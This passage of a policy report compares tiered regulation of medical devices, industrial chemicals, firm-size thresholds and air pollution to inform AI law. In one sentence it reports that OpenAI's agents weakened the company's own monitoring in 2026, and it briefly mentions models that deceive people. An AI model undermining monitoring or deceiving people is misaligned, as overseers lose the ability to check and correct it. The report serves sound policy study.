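This could mislead researchers. Suppose one type of device causes 1 serious injury a year and another causes 4, but the incomplete database records 0.1 for each, so a researcher matches them as equally safe. The FDA then moves the safer type to Class I, and in the same year the database starts to include manufacturers' reports. Recorded injuries rise to 1 and 4, and the method would estimate that the move prevented 3 injuries a year, although neither device has changed.

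The published numbers show signs of this. Before the moves, the affected types had 0.14 recorded hospitalisations a year, yet the estimated fall is 1.77. Since hospitalisations cannot fall by more than their starting level, the estimate must mean that recorded cases rose much more in the comparison group.

Rogers accepts that the wider coverage probably inflated the fall but argues that a real improvement remains. Serious events fell even in reports from hospitals and other sources outside the manufacturers. From roughly seven years after the moves, recalls of the affected types were about half the comparison level, although recall data begin only in 2000. Both checks make it less likely that the fall is purely a data error. The 2015 episode is less helpful because the database was no longer changing in the same way, so a data error would also have produced no effect that year.

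Fiedler agrees that moving devices from Class III to Class II can greatly increase patents and new products, but doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the types the FDA chose to move were unusual. The FDA chose the types for the 1998 action partly because their characteristics were well understood and no recent deaths had been reported.

The estimates have changed a good deal between versions. The earliest figures in the table come from a research brief that Rogers wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The middle column comes from the November 2023 version of Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*.

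| Result | February 2023 | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II: rise in patents and submissions | 200% | 189–470% | 140–315% |
| Class III to II: prices of procedures | Down 40% | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Class II to I: fall in hospitalisations | Lower adverse events, no figure | 93–97% | 61–71% |
| Class II to I: benefit per device type per year | $22 million | $53 million | $53 million |
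| Possible further candidates in Class II | About 2,500 types, worth up to $55 billion a year | About 2,500 types, worth up to $132 billion a year | Types more than about 63 years old |

The paper's estimated effect on invention has stayed large across versions. Its broadest policy claim was rightly dropped, since $132 billion would have been 77 percent of yearly American spending on medical devices. Every version reports an increase in hospitalisations after devices move from Class III to II, which ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) also mentioned. In the November 2023 version, the rise in adverse events disappeared in a check on six device types once Rogers adjusted for device use. The 2025 version links devices to procedures differently and has too few matches to repeat the check. Rogers's *Research Statement* listed the paper as under review at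 the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Where the two kinds of study clash

The recall researchers and Rogers agree that the 510(k) is a weak guarantee of safety. Kadakia and colleagues want to add safeguards against bad predicates, and Lee and colleagues want more clinical evidence. Rogers would drop the 510(k) for suitable devices and rely more on the courts. These proposals all go beyond what the data can establish, because the recall studies include no devices under a stricter rule, and Rogers observes reclassification only for devices that the FDA already thought fairly safe.

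The conflict is smaller once we account for the age of the technology. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II stops worsening the mix of injuries when the type has existed for about 30 years, and that moving one from Class II to I stops doing so at about 63 years. The fitted lines are rough, and one check shows no statistically significant effect of age for moves from Class II to I. But Everhart and colleagues, using quite different data, found a similar pattern, with slightly fewer recalls for devices with older predicates. A regulator can plausibly relax its checks once manufacturers know how a product fails and have written that knowledge into standards.

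### What follows for general-purpose models

General-purpose models are too new to meet any such age limit. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and developers were still discovering new kinds of failure in 2026, when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own monitoring. The results for hospital beds and ventilator tubing therefore offer little support for light duties on new models. The results on invention are more relevant, because they suggest that putting a harmless model in the top tier could prevent useful products from being developed, a loss that compliance costs alone would understate.

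Besides letting small changes build up, an AI law that copied the 510(k) could clear a new model by comparison with one whose faults had not had time to appear. In the sample of Everhart and colleagues, a medical device's newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average, whereas an AI model's predecessor may be only months old. A regulator that used such a rule should at least refuse comparisons with a model that has an unresolved serious incident.

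The FDA has already faced a similar choice over AI in radiology. In October 2025, a petition asked it to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage software from the 510(k) process if the maker already had clearance for a similar product. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, it cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process in 2025, so the exemption could have affected many products.

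The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements. It also noted that modern foundation models can do many tasks with little specific training. Clearance for one task is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform on another.

The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI either. In August, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposal as sorting risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice.

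Liability is a less dependable substitute for review in AI than it was for devices. Courts have not settled how far the developer of a general-purpose model is liable for harm caused by a user or by another company's product that uses the model. Even clear rules would do little to deter a developer with few assets. Rogers suggests requiring small device companies to buy liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their products.

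For AI, the premium could be prohibitive. The developer in the earlier example had €10 million in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing €1 billion of damage. An insurer covering the whole amount would have to charge at least €10 million, which is everything the developer owns. The developer would have to make the model safer, find a richer partner or give up the release. That would be reasonable if the insurer had estimated the risk correctly, but insurers have little experience of such accidents.

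A government that moves AI models to a lower tier should make sure that someone can measure the effects. Rogers could attempt the study only because device makers must report deaths and serious injuries for devices in every class. Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models applies only in the upper tier. If the Commission raised the compute threshold, providers would no longer have to report incidents for the models that dropped out of that tier, and a later researcher would find fewer recorded incidents whether or not the models had become safer.

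## Chemical rules and audits of company files

Regulators of industrial chemicals have often lacked anything like the injury reports that Rogers used to study medical devices. The EU and the United States made nearly opposite choices about whether to require safety data from every chemical company, and German authorities have audited thousands of the files that companies submitted under the EU's rules.

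### Two laws on industrial chemicals

The EU adopted its chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in 2006. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a file on its properties. Without registration, the company may not sell the substance, a rule known as "no data, no market". *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* explains that registration is not strictly an approval before sale. The company bears the burden of proof and has to show how people can use the substance safely.

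Every company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical has to submit a file, and its contents depend on the quantity. According to *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, the law counts tonnes per manufacturer or importer, and each higher tonnage band adds requirements to those of the bands below. The table lists the main health tests, based on *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (Botham, Cronin and colleagues, 2023).

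| Tonnes a year | Main health tests added in this band |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, gene mutation in bacteria, a single oral dose |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a screening test for effects on reproduction, more tests for genetic damage |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study, a study of unborn animals in one species |
| Above 1,000 | A study of unborn animals in a second species, a full reproduction study, in some cases a long-term or cancer study |

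REACH therefore combines a uniform duty with tiers. The tonnage bands roughly indicate how many people are exposed to a chemical. They also reflect what companies can afford, since sales of a few tonnes a year could hardly cover the cost of a cancer study.

Botham and colleagues found that 39 percent of substances (4,901) are in the lowest band, where the tests show little about long-term exposure, cancer or harm to unborn children. Only 19 percent (2,335) are in the top band, where the tests cover every health concern on the researchers' list. These figures are based on what the law requires for each band, and the files may contain less. Several of the researchers work for chemical companies, and they want to fill the gaps with newer methods that use fewer animals.

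The American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, imposed no general duty on companies to supply data. Chemicals already in use could stay on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show grounds for concern before it could order tests, which it often could not do without the tests. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews, and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

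Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before producing a new chemical, but they only had to submit the test data they already had. According to the same audit, EPA estimated that about 15 percent of the notices included any health or safety data. A company that ran a test and got a bad result had to hand it over, which gave companies an incentive not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same incentive for an AI developer whose duties would grow if it found that its model deceived people.

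Even when EPA had the data, it needed much more to restrict a chemical. It banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 after about ten years of work, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction, and it must not consider costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It can order the tests it needs to evaluate a chemical without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. A company must now wait for EPA's decision before producing a new chemical, but previously it could start after 90 days if EPA did nothing. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that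 American companies still imported.

The reform also introduced risk tiers for existing chemicals. EPA classifies a chemical as high-priority if its hazard and people's exposure to it may create an unreasonable risk. EPA then has about three years to evaluate the chemical and, if it finds such a risk, about two more to issue restrictions. It can classify a chemical as low-priority only if it has enough information to show that the chemical does not meet the high-priority standard. If EPA asks for more information and still cannot decide, the chemical becomes high-priority.

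That cautious default applies only to chemicals that EPA has begun to sort. The law required EPA, by the end of 2019, to be evaluating 20 high-priority chemicals and to have designated 20 others as low-priority. EPA lists about 42,000 chemicals in active use. At a rate of 20 every three years, evaluating them all would take about 6,300 years. Nearly all chemicals are therefore in neither class, and their makers have no general duty to produce safety data.

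EPA is also late in reviewing new chemicals. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), from an American law firm, counts 571 pending submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, and reports that reviews still take longer than the 90 days the law allows. Requiring EPA to reach a decision protects the public better than the old rule did, but it also delays harmless products when EPA is short of staff.

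The unsorted American chemicals are in much the same position as AI models just below the EU's compute threshold, which stay in the lower tier unless the European Commission acts.

### How German authorities audited the files

When a company submits a REACH file, ECHA first checks whether it is complete, not whether the data are good. Two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency, therefore audited the files. According to BfR, they audited more than 3,800 files for substances at 100 tonnes a year or more.

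The first round covered substances above 1,000 tonnes. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) reports that the auditors checked 1,932 files by hand in five months, or about 18 per working day. They looked at seven requirements, including how easily the substance breaks down in the environment and whether it harms reproduction. They could evaluate 1,814 of the files, and 58 percent of these failed at least one requirement, according to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance*. The agency's press release, *Chemicals Regulation REACH*, adds that 27 percent failed two or more. Often the company had tested a different material from the one it registered, or the study did not follow an accepted guideline.

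The quick check left many requirements undecided because companies had offered an argument instead of a test. REACH allows a company to use test results from a chemically similar substance ("read-across"), combine several weaker studies ("weight of evidence"), or ask for a waiver, for example because a test is technically impossible. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined these arguments for the substances above 1,000 tonnes.

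The third part covered substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 files for eight requirements, then checked the companies' arguments in a random sample of 500. They found that 45 percent of the entries met the requirement and 24 percent failed. They could not judge the other 31 percent, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 24 to 55 percent.

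Oertel and colleagues conclude that at least 46 percent of the files fail a requirement, because 46 percent fail the one on harm to water organisms and other wildlife. The true share is probably higher, since other files may fail only other requirements. With eight requirements and an average failure rate of 24 percent, a file has about 1.9 failures on average. If failures were independent, about 89 percent of files would have at least one. They are probably not independent, because a careless company is likely to fail several requirements, so the share must be somewhere between 46 percent and nearly all.

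### Arguments in place of tests

In the larger set of 2,053 files, only 12 percent of entries contained a standard test on the registered substance. In 57 percent, the company relied on a waiver or substitute data. Read-across was the most common substitute, and 61 percent of read-across arguments passed the auditors' formal check.

REACH lets a company skip the 90-day study under specific conditions. In the sample, 35 arguments referred to those conditions, and the auditors rejected 21 of the 35. Companies often argued that a 28-day study had shown no harmful effect, but that is a valid reason only if the company also shows that the substance is unreactive, does not dissolve, cannot be inhaled or absorbed, and reaches people only in limited amounts. Another 47 waivers did not refer clearly to any rule, and the auditors judged 25 of those obviously insufficient or false.

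These results are lenient to companies in one respect. The auditors checked whether an argument had the required parts but did not judge the science, so a well-organised but wrong argument would pass. The 45 percent of entries that met the requirement also include some in which the company had only proposed a test. Companies need ECHA's permission before running the larger animal studies. The audit may be too strict in other places, since ECHA might accept some of what the auditors rejected.

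A quick first screening missed more than half of the failures on the genetic damage requirement. It found that 14 percent of entries failed and left 54 percent undecided. After the auditors examined the arguments in the random sample, 32 percent had failed and 11 percent were undecided. An authority that reads only the first layer of an AI developer's safety documentation could underestimate failures as badly.

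### Whether the failure rate depends on the band

The German project produced comparable figures for the two upper bands only.

| | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Above 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Latest files included | March 2017 | March 2014 |
| Entries that met the requirement | 45% | 34% |
| Entries that failed | 24% | 33% |
| Entries that met the requirement on unborn animals | 56% | 19% |

The files for substances in the upper tonnage band appear to be worse, but Oertel and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. When a company had tested a different material without explaining why, auditors failed the entry immediately in the upper band but first looked for a justification in the lower band. Companies in the lower band also had three more years to learn, during which ECHA published its guidance on read-across.

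The duties also differ. Above 1,000 tonnes, a company must study unborn animals in two species instead of one. If companies supplied each study independently at the lower band's rate of 56 percent, about 31 percent would supply both. That would account for much of the gap between 56 and 19 percent. A higher tier has more requirements to fail, so a higher failure rate does not by itself mean that its companies are less careful.

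There is no comparable audit below 100 tonnes, where most substances are. Britain has run its own version of REACH since 2021, and *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*, from its regulator HSE, breaks the checks down by tonnage. But HSE completed only 13 checks that year, six of which led to draft decisions, so the sample is too small to compare tonnage bands.

The full reproduction study was particularly hard to audit in the middle band. It is compulsory above 1,000 tonnes, but between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a company needs it only if earlier results give cause for concern. The auditors could not search every file for such results, so they left 76 percent of the middle band's entries for this study undecided, compared with 39 percent in the top band. Making a duty depend on a company's own earlier findings may prevent unnecessary tests, but it makes compliance much harder for an outsider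 to check.

### ECHA's own checks

ECHA examines some files in depth and can order the company to supply missing data. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks, or 74 percent, according to the Food Packaging Forum. ECHA concentrated on substances of potential concern, so that rate may not hold for all files. The German random sample gives a better estimate of how common faults are, although checks aimed at the worst files find more faults per check.

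The law originally required ECHA to check 5 percent of files and has required 20 percent since 2019, as JD Supra reports. By the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 23 percent of all registrations, and 34 percent of those at 100 tonnes or more, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. In 2024 it carried out 313 checks on 272 substances, bringing the total since 2009 to 3,200 of the more than 20,000 substances on the register. At the 2024 rate, ECHA would need about 60 years to check the rest once.

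A company that skips a study can generally keep selling the substance while ECHA checks the file and waits for the missing data. Suppose the study costs €150,000, the chance of a check is 34 percent, and the only consequence of a check is having to run the study. Skipping it then costs €51,000 on average, paid later. Under these assumptions, a company that cares only about money will skip the study. A duty like this needs either frequent checks or a penalty larger than the cost of complying.

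According to the EU Transition Pathways platform, ECHA's fourth report on the operation of REACH (2026) found that the quality of files has improved. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that data availability and quality remain a problem and that companies do not update their files promptly.

### Ways into a lighter class

A company can reduce its data duties under REACH by reporting a lower tonnage. The law intends this when the company really makes less of the substance, but a company may also be tempted to move down a tonnage band to avoid an expensive study that ECHA has already requested. ECHA's decisions generally disregard changes that a company makes to its file after receiving the draft decision, which blocks the simplest way to do this. No agency seems to have published a count of companies that moved down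 a band, or of those that did so to avoid a test.

The bands also have a gap, because the law counts tonnes per company. If twelve companies each import 9 tonnes of the same substance, Europeans are exposed to 108 tonnes of it, but every importer is in the lowest band. A single company importing all 108 tonnes would need a 90-day study.

A company can also lower its obligations by declaring a substance an intermediate, meaning that it is used up in making another chemical. If the company handles the substance under strictly controlled conditions, it needs to submit little more than the information it already has. Even at more than 1,000 tonnes, an intermediate that travels between sites must undergo only the tests required in the lowest tonnage band. These lighter requirements make sense for a substance that never leaves sealed equipment, but the classification depends on how the company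 describes its own process. ECHA has questioned some companies whose reported uses did not fit the definition. The definition is technical, so some of these will have been honest mistakes, and there is no good estimate of how many were deliberate attempts to avoid stricter requirements.

### Small volumes and forever chemicals

The United States reviews a new chemical more lightly if a company makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of it a year. Under this low-volume exemption, the company files a shorter application instead of the full notice, and EPA normally reviews it within 30 days. EPA can refuse the exemption if it suspects a serious risk.

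Companies used the exemption for PFAS, a large group of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease. They are often called forever chemicals because they hardly break down, and some can cause cancer or reduce fertility. EPA counted about 600 low-volume exemptions for PFAS by 2021. In April of that year it said it expected to refuse most new ones, and in December 2024 it changed its rules so that new PFAS no longer qualify. The change did not cancel the exemptions companies already held. Beveridge & Diamond's June update treats the amended rules as still in force.

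The companies probably did make small quantities, so this was mostly not strategic downgrading. But quantity was a poor guide to risk. If a company releases 5 tonnes a year of a substance that never breaks down, 200 tonnes will be in the environment after 40 years. If the substance breaks down within months, there will never be more than a few tonnes. An annual tonnage limit treats the two substances alike. The limits also apply to each exemption separately, so 600 exemptions of 10 tonnes could have allowed up to 6,000 tonnes a year.

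The United States later tried a more uniform duty for these chemicals. In October 2023 EPA required every company that had made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report what it knew about them, with no minimum quantity. In November 2025 the agency proposed several exemptions, including one for imported finished goods, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*. In April 2026 it postponed the reporting but left the exemptions undecided. A duty without a threshold reaches companies that hardly know they are covered, such as an importer of coated raincoats, and pressure to reintroduce thresholds is strong.

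The EU's data duty did not work well for PFAS either. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (November 2026) that "no data, no market" had largely remained theoretical for PFAS, since the law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of them. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400. Many are presumably made in quantities that require few or no tests. REACH also exempts polymers from registration, including the non-stick coating PTFE, one of the best-known PFAS.

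Restricting a single PFAS takes the EU five years on average, and companies often replace a banned one with a chemically similar one. In 2023 five countries therefore proposed restricting all PFAS together. ECHA's committees finished their assessment on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

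### The abandoned revision of REACH

The European Commission had planned to fix some of these weaknesses by revising the rules. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU, the revision was supposed to improve the compliance of registration files, identify substances with critical hazards more reliably and simplify the rules on restrictions. The Commission first announced the revision in 2020 and postponed it several times, and its internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025.

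On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. Roswall argued that companies needed legal certainty. According to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*, the Commission instead intends to simplify parts of the law through committees of national experts, which can change technical details without a new act, and to improve enforcement against non-compliant products. The German chemical industry association VCI welcomed the decision.

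The tonnage bands and the rules on polymers therefore stay largely as they are. REACH has been in force since 2007, and even a well-documented fault in company files was not enough to reopen it. Legislators who want a different floor in an AI law would be wise to include it from the start.

### How far tonnage resembles training compute

Tonnage, like training compute, is a figure that companies know early and can prove from ordinary business records. Both are also incomplete measures of risk, because tonnage leaves out toxicity and compute leaves out what people do with a model. Suppose a company sells 5 tonnes a year of a substance that is harmful at a dose of one milligram, and 500 tonnes of another that is harmful at one gram. The first amounts to 5 billion harmful doses and the second to half a billion, but REACH requires far more data on the second.

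REACH partly corrects for this. According to *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, the earliest registration deadline, in 2010, applied to substances with known concerns about cancer, genetic damage or reproduction as well as to those above 1,000 tonnes. An AI law could likewise set the earliest deadline for any model with a known dangerous ability, whatever its compute. But this would cover only dangers that somebody has already found, while a data duty is meant to find the others.

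The important difference between tonnage and compute thresholds is that a company that avoids a tonnage threshold also reduces exposure. Cutting production from 120 tonnes to 90 to save on tests cuts people's exposure by about a quarter, so regulators can be fairly relaxed about it, as they can about some factories staying below air-pollution thresholds. Training with less compute, by contrast, need not make a model less capable. The EU also has not had to adjust the tonnage bands for technical progress, as it would a compute threshold, because a tonne of benzene is as toxic today as it was in 2007.

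Exposure to a model depends on how many people use it and for what, so the number of users is a closer equivalent of tonnage than compute is. But it shares a weakness with tonnage. As PFAS showed, a small quantity can do great harm if it lasts, and a model cannot be recalled once its developer has published the weights. For such models, the law should consider the danger of a single copy, however few people have downloaded it.

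### What the uniform duty achieved

REACH produced what *Global Analysis* calls the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history. By 2014 it covered 9,801 substances, whereas EPA had ordered tests for fewer than 200 by 2005. Some of the European data existed before REACH, and the totals measure different things, but these factors can't explain so large a difference. The REACH files also made the German audits possible, while the missing American files could not be audited.

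Researchers had predicted that full compliance with the uniform duty would require an enormous number of animal tests. Fewer were needed because companies registered fewer chemicals than expected, according to *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)*. Some of the missing chemicals may never have been in use, and companies may have dropped others because the tests would have cost too much, which would be a hidden drawback of the duty.

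Companies met the duty to submit a file far more often than the duty to submit adequate data. This weakens the case for baseline duties in an AI law. In the worked example, those duties cut the expected harm of a dangerous model from 100 to 60. If 24 percent of providers complied only on paper, as in the middle band of the German audit, and paper compliance prevented no harm, the expected harm would be about 70. The net saving per dangerous model in the lower tier would fall from 39 to about 29. The baseline would still be worth having in many cases, but only once the regulator missed 28 percent of dangerous models, compared with 21 percent before.

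Legislators could reduce compliance that exists only on paper by requiring specific tests, since auditors could quickly confirm a standard study but struggled to assess arguments. Botham and colleagues would prefer that the law name the health concerns and leave the methods to guidance that can change, because a fixed list may be out of date as soon as it appears. Their point is even stronger for AI, where tests become outdated much faster than animal studies do. As a reasonable compromise, the law could require every provider to test for certain dangers, and an authority could publish the current tests. Providers would have to justify any substitute.

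The AI Act's baseline is also weaker than REACH's because AI providers hand over their technical documentation only when the authorities ask, whereas under REACH every file goes to the agency. The AI Office could still estimate how common deficient files are by requesting documentation from a random sample of providers. If it drew 30 providers and half of their files were deficient, it could be 95 percent confident that the true share was between roughly 32 and 68 percent. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell whether the problem is rare or widespread. ECHA cannot learn this from its checks of suspicious files, however many it carries out.

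## How companies respond to thresholds and to uniform duties

The German auditors could read only the files that companies had submitted. Companies that kept their output below a threshold, or dropped a product because a duty made it unprofitable, submitted none. Economists look for such companies by comparing industry-wide statistics from before and after a rule, or on both sides of a threshold.

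### How to measure bunching

To find out whether firms avoid a threshold, researchers compare the number of firms of each size with the number they would expect without the threshold. They estimate the expected number by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes well away from the threshold, or by using counts from before the rule existed. In the invented example below, a law imposes duties on firms with 50 or more employees.

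| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 47 | 102 | 110 | +8 |
| 48 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| 49 | 98 | 170 | +72 |
| 50 | 96 | 30 | −66 |
| 51 | 94 | 58 | −36 |
| 52 | 92 | 84 | −8 |
| 53 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 110 more firms than expected just below the threshold and 110 fewer just above it, so 110 firms seem to have stayed small. The largest of these would otherwise have had 52 employees. If staying at 49 costs such a firm €9,000 a year in lost profit, the duties it avoids must cost at least that much. Firms that would have had 53 employees did not stay at 49. If the loss grows with the square of the shortfall, as in the earlier model of jumps at a threshold, doing so would have cost them €16,000 a year. The duties would therefore cost between €9,000 and €16,000 a year.

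The estimate depends on knowing how much profit a firm loses by staying small. If the loss were a tenth as large, the same table would imply that the duties cost a tenth as much. *The Costs of Firm Growth* therefore treats more bunching as a sign of a heavier burden only if firms find the measured quantity equally easy to adjust. The 30 firms still at 50 employees are also a reason for caution, because they could have avoided the duties by employing one person fewer. Some may not know about the threshold or be able to dismiss anyone.

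### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, begin to apply at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms to estimate what these laws cost. Its model assumes that managers differ in talent and that better managers run larger firms, so the threshold does damage by keeping some good managers from expanding their firms.

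Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. A firm with 50 employees who each cost €40,000 a year would pay €46,000 a year. The loss to the economy depends mainly on whether wages can fall. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at below 1 percent of GDP if wages could fall freely and above 5 percent if they could not, because workers whom larger firms no longer hired would then stay unemployed. The main losers were workers, and the main winners were small firms, which hire from the same labour market but are exempt from the duties.

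Some firms may avoid the threshold only by underreporting their employees. Researchers at the French statistics office, INSEE, reported in 2010 that the excess of firms just below 50 employees was much clearer in tax records than in payroll declarations. A firm that reports 49 employees but has 52 has not restricted its hiring, so the economic damage is smaller than the tax records suggest, but its workers still lose their works council.

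France changed the rule in 2019. A firm now generally has to stay above the threshold for five consecutive years before the duties begin, so it can grow without worrying that a temporary increase will trigger them. A similar delay would make little sense for AI models, because most would be obsolete before their duties began.

### American companies and their shareholders

Several American disclosure rules apply once a company's public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold, exceeds a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching of companies below three such thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, the study compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution before the rules, and companies can stay below a threshold by changing their mix of debt and equity.

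Ewens and colleagues estimate that various disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value, or $8.2 million for a company worth $200 million. The costs affected private companies' decisions to go public more than listed companies' decisions to leave the market, but the costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies.

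Measuring bunching alone would have missed the effect on private companies, because a company that never lists its shares has no public float. A count of models would likewise miss any model that a developer gave up because of the duties above a compute threshold.

Companies' avoidance of a threshold can also fade. American securities law requires an outside auditor to check a company's internal financial controls if its float is above $75 million. Companies did not noticeably bunch just below that level between 1993 and 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced the requirement. They bunched modestly from 2003 to 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. The decline could mean that compliance had become cheap. But a company's float also moves with its share price, which managers cannot set, so bunching can be modest even when compliance costs are considerable.

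### Factories that leave the "major source" class

American air pollution law offers a better test of whether avoidance reduces risk, because its threshold is based on the harmful emissions themselves. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources must meet standards based on the best-performing plants in their industry. Smaller plants, called "area sources", have lighter standards or none.

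A plant's class depends on its potential to emit, which is the most it could release given its design and any enforceable limits. A plant can therefore leave the upper class by accepting a limit in its permit, even if nothing changes at the site. EPA calls such a plant a synthetic minor source, as distinct from a true minor source, which physically cannot emit more than the threshold.

For years EPA worried that plants would get below the threshold by meeting the strict standards, and then no longer have to meet them. It responded with a policy known as "once in, always in", which kept plants under the standards even after they fell below the threshold. Governments have disagreed about the policy since.

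| Year | Rule for a plant that gets below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1995 | "Once in, always in": after a standard's first compliance date, the plant stays under it permanently |
| 2018 | EPA withdraws the policy, so the plant can leave at any time |
| 2020 | EPA makes the withdrawal a formal rule |
| 2024 | Plants in certain industries have to keep meeting the strict standards because of seven persistent pollutants, including mercury |
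| 2025 | Congress cancels the 2024 rule |
| 2026 | EPA's text restoring the 2020 rule takes effect |

EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) explains the exception for the seven pollutants, which Congress singled out in the Act. President Trump signed the resolution cancelling the rule on 20 June 2025. According to Harvard EELP's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, EPA published the repeal on 2 January 2026. EPA estimates in *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) that companies will save $65.5 million a year. After such a resolution, an agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress authorises it.

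Both positions have a sound argument about incentives. A plant that emits 12 tons of a pollutant gains no legal advantage by cutting to 9 under "once in, always in", but under the 2020 rule it can leave the class by doing so. This kind of avoidance is useful because 3 fewer tons reach the neighbours. The strict standard may already have brought another plant down to 1 ton, however. EPA (2023) warned that such a plant could accept a limit of 9.9 tons, leave the class and emit more than before. An increase of 8.9 tons would cancel the reductions of almost three plants that went from 12 to 9.

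### What the reclassified plants did

EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2020) indicates roughly how many plants could leave the major-source category. Of about 7,183 major sources, roughly a third emitted less than 75 percent of the threshold. If all of these had reclassified, the cost of new permits would have exceeded the savings in the first year, but they would have saved about $90.6 million a year after that.

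*Review of Reclassification Actions* (Torres, 2020), an EPA memorandum, also describes each of 69 plants that had reclassified since January 2018 or were about to. Most were factories that apply coatings, such as furniture makers. In the first group of 34 plants, 20 of the 21 coaters had met the strict standard by using paints and glues with little or no hazardous content, and their new permits require them to continue. They had already redesigned their products, and going back would have been expensive.

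Three power and boiler plants in that group reduced emissions in order to reclassify, by ending their use of coal, shutting down boilers or accepting limits on natural gas. Defenders of the 2020 rule had hoped for such reductions, but they were rare. Most plants kept the same controls and dropped some monitoring and paperwork, so they changed class without changing the risk. According to E&E News' *EPA ditches toxics policy, industry shrugs*, EPA found an effect on potential emissions at only one of the 69 plants, and expected it to be modest.

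The sample is weak evidence about later cases. EPA had learned of these plants through its normal contacts with permitting authorities and could not tell whether they were representative. Plants that can reclassify without making any changes probably do so first. Torres also compared permits, which set out what a plant may do, and did not measure emissions years later. In 2023 EPA noted that some plants had reclassified without sending the required notification.

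EPA's projection was less reassuring than its sample. The agency calculated that about 130 plants in seven industries could turn down their pollution controls if they left the class, and that emissions could rise by 900 to 1,260 tons a year. Under other assumptions, emissions could fall by 180 tons. EDF, an environmental group, considered the projection extremely conservative because controls would deteriorate over time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) replied that EPA had no factual basis for expecting significant increases. There seems to be no later study of measured emissions at the reclassified plants that could settle the disagreement.

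### A law that binds nearly everyone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied recent example of broad duties. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever its size. Some of its duties depend on risk or size. A company has to assess the impact of data processing in advance only if the risk to people is likely to be high, and organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from some record-keeping. But a small web shop still owes many of the same duties as Google.

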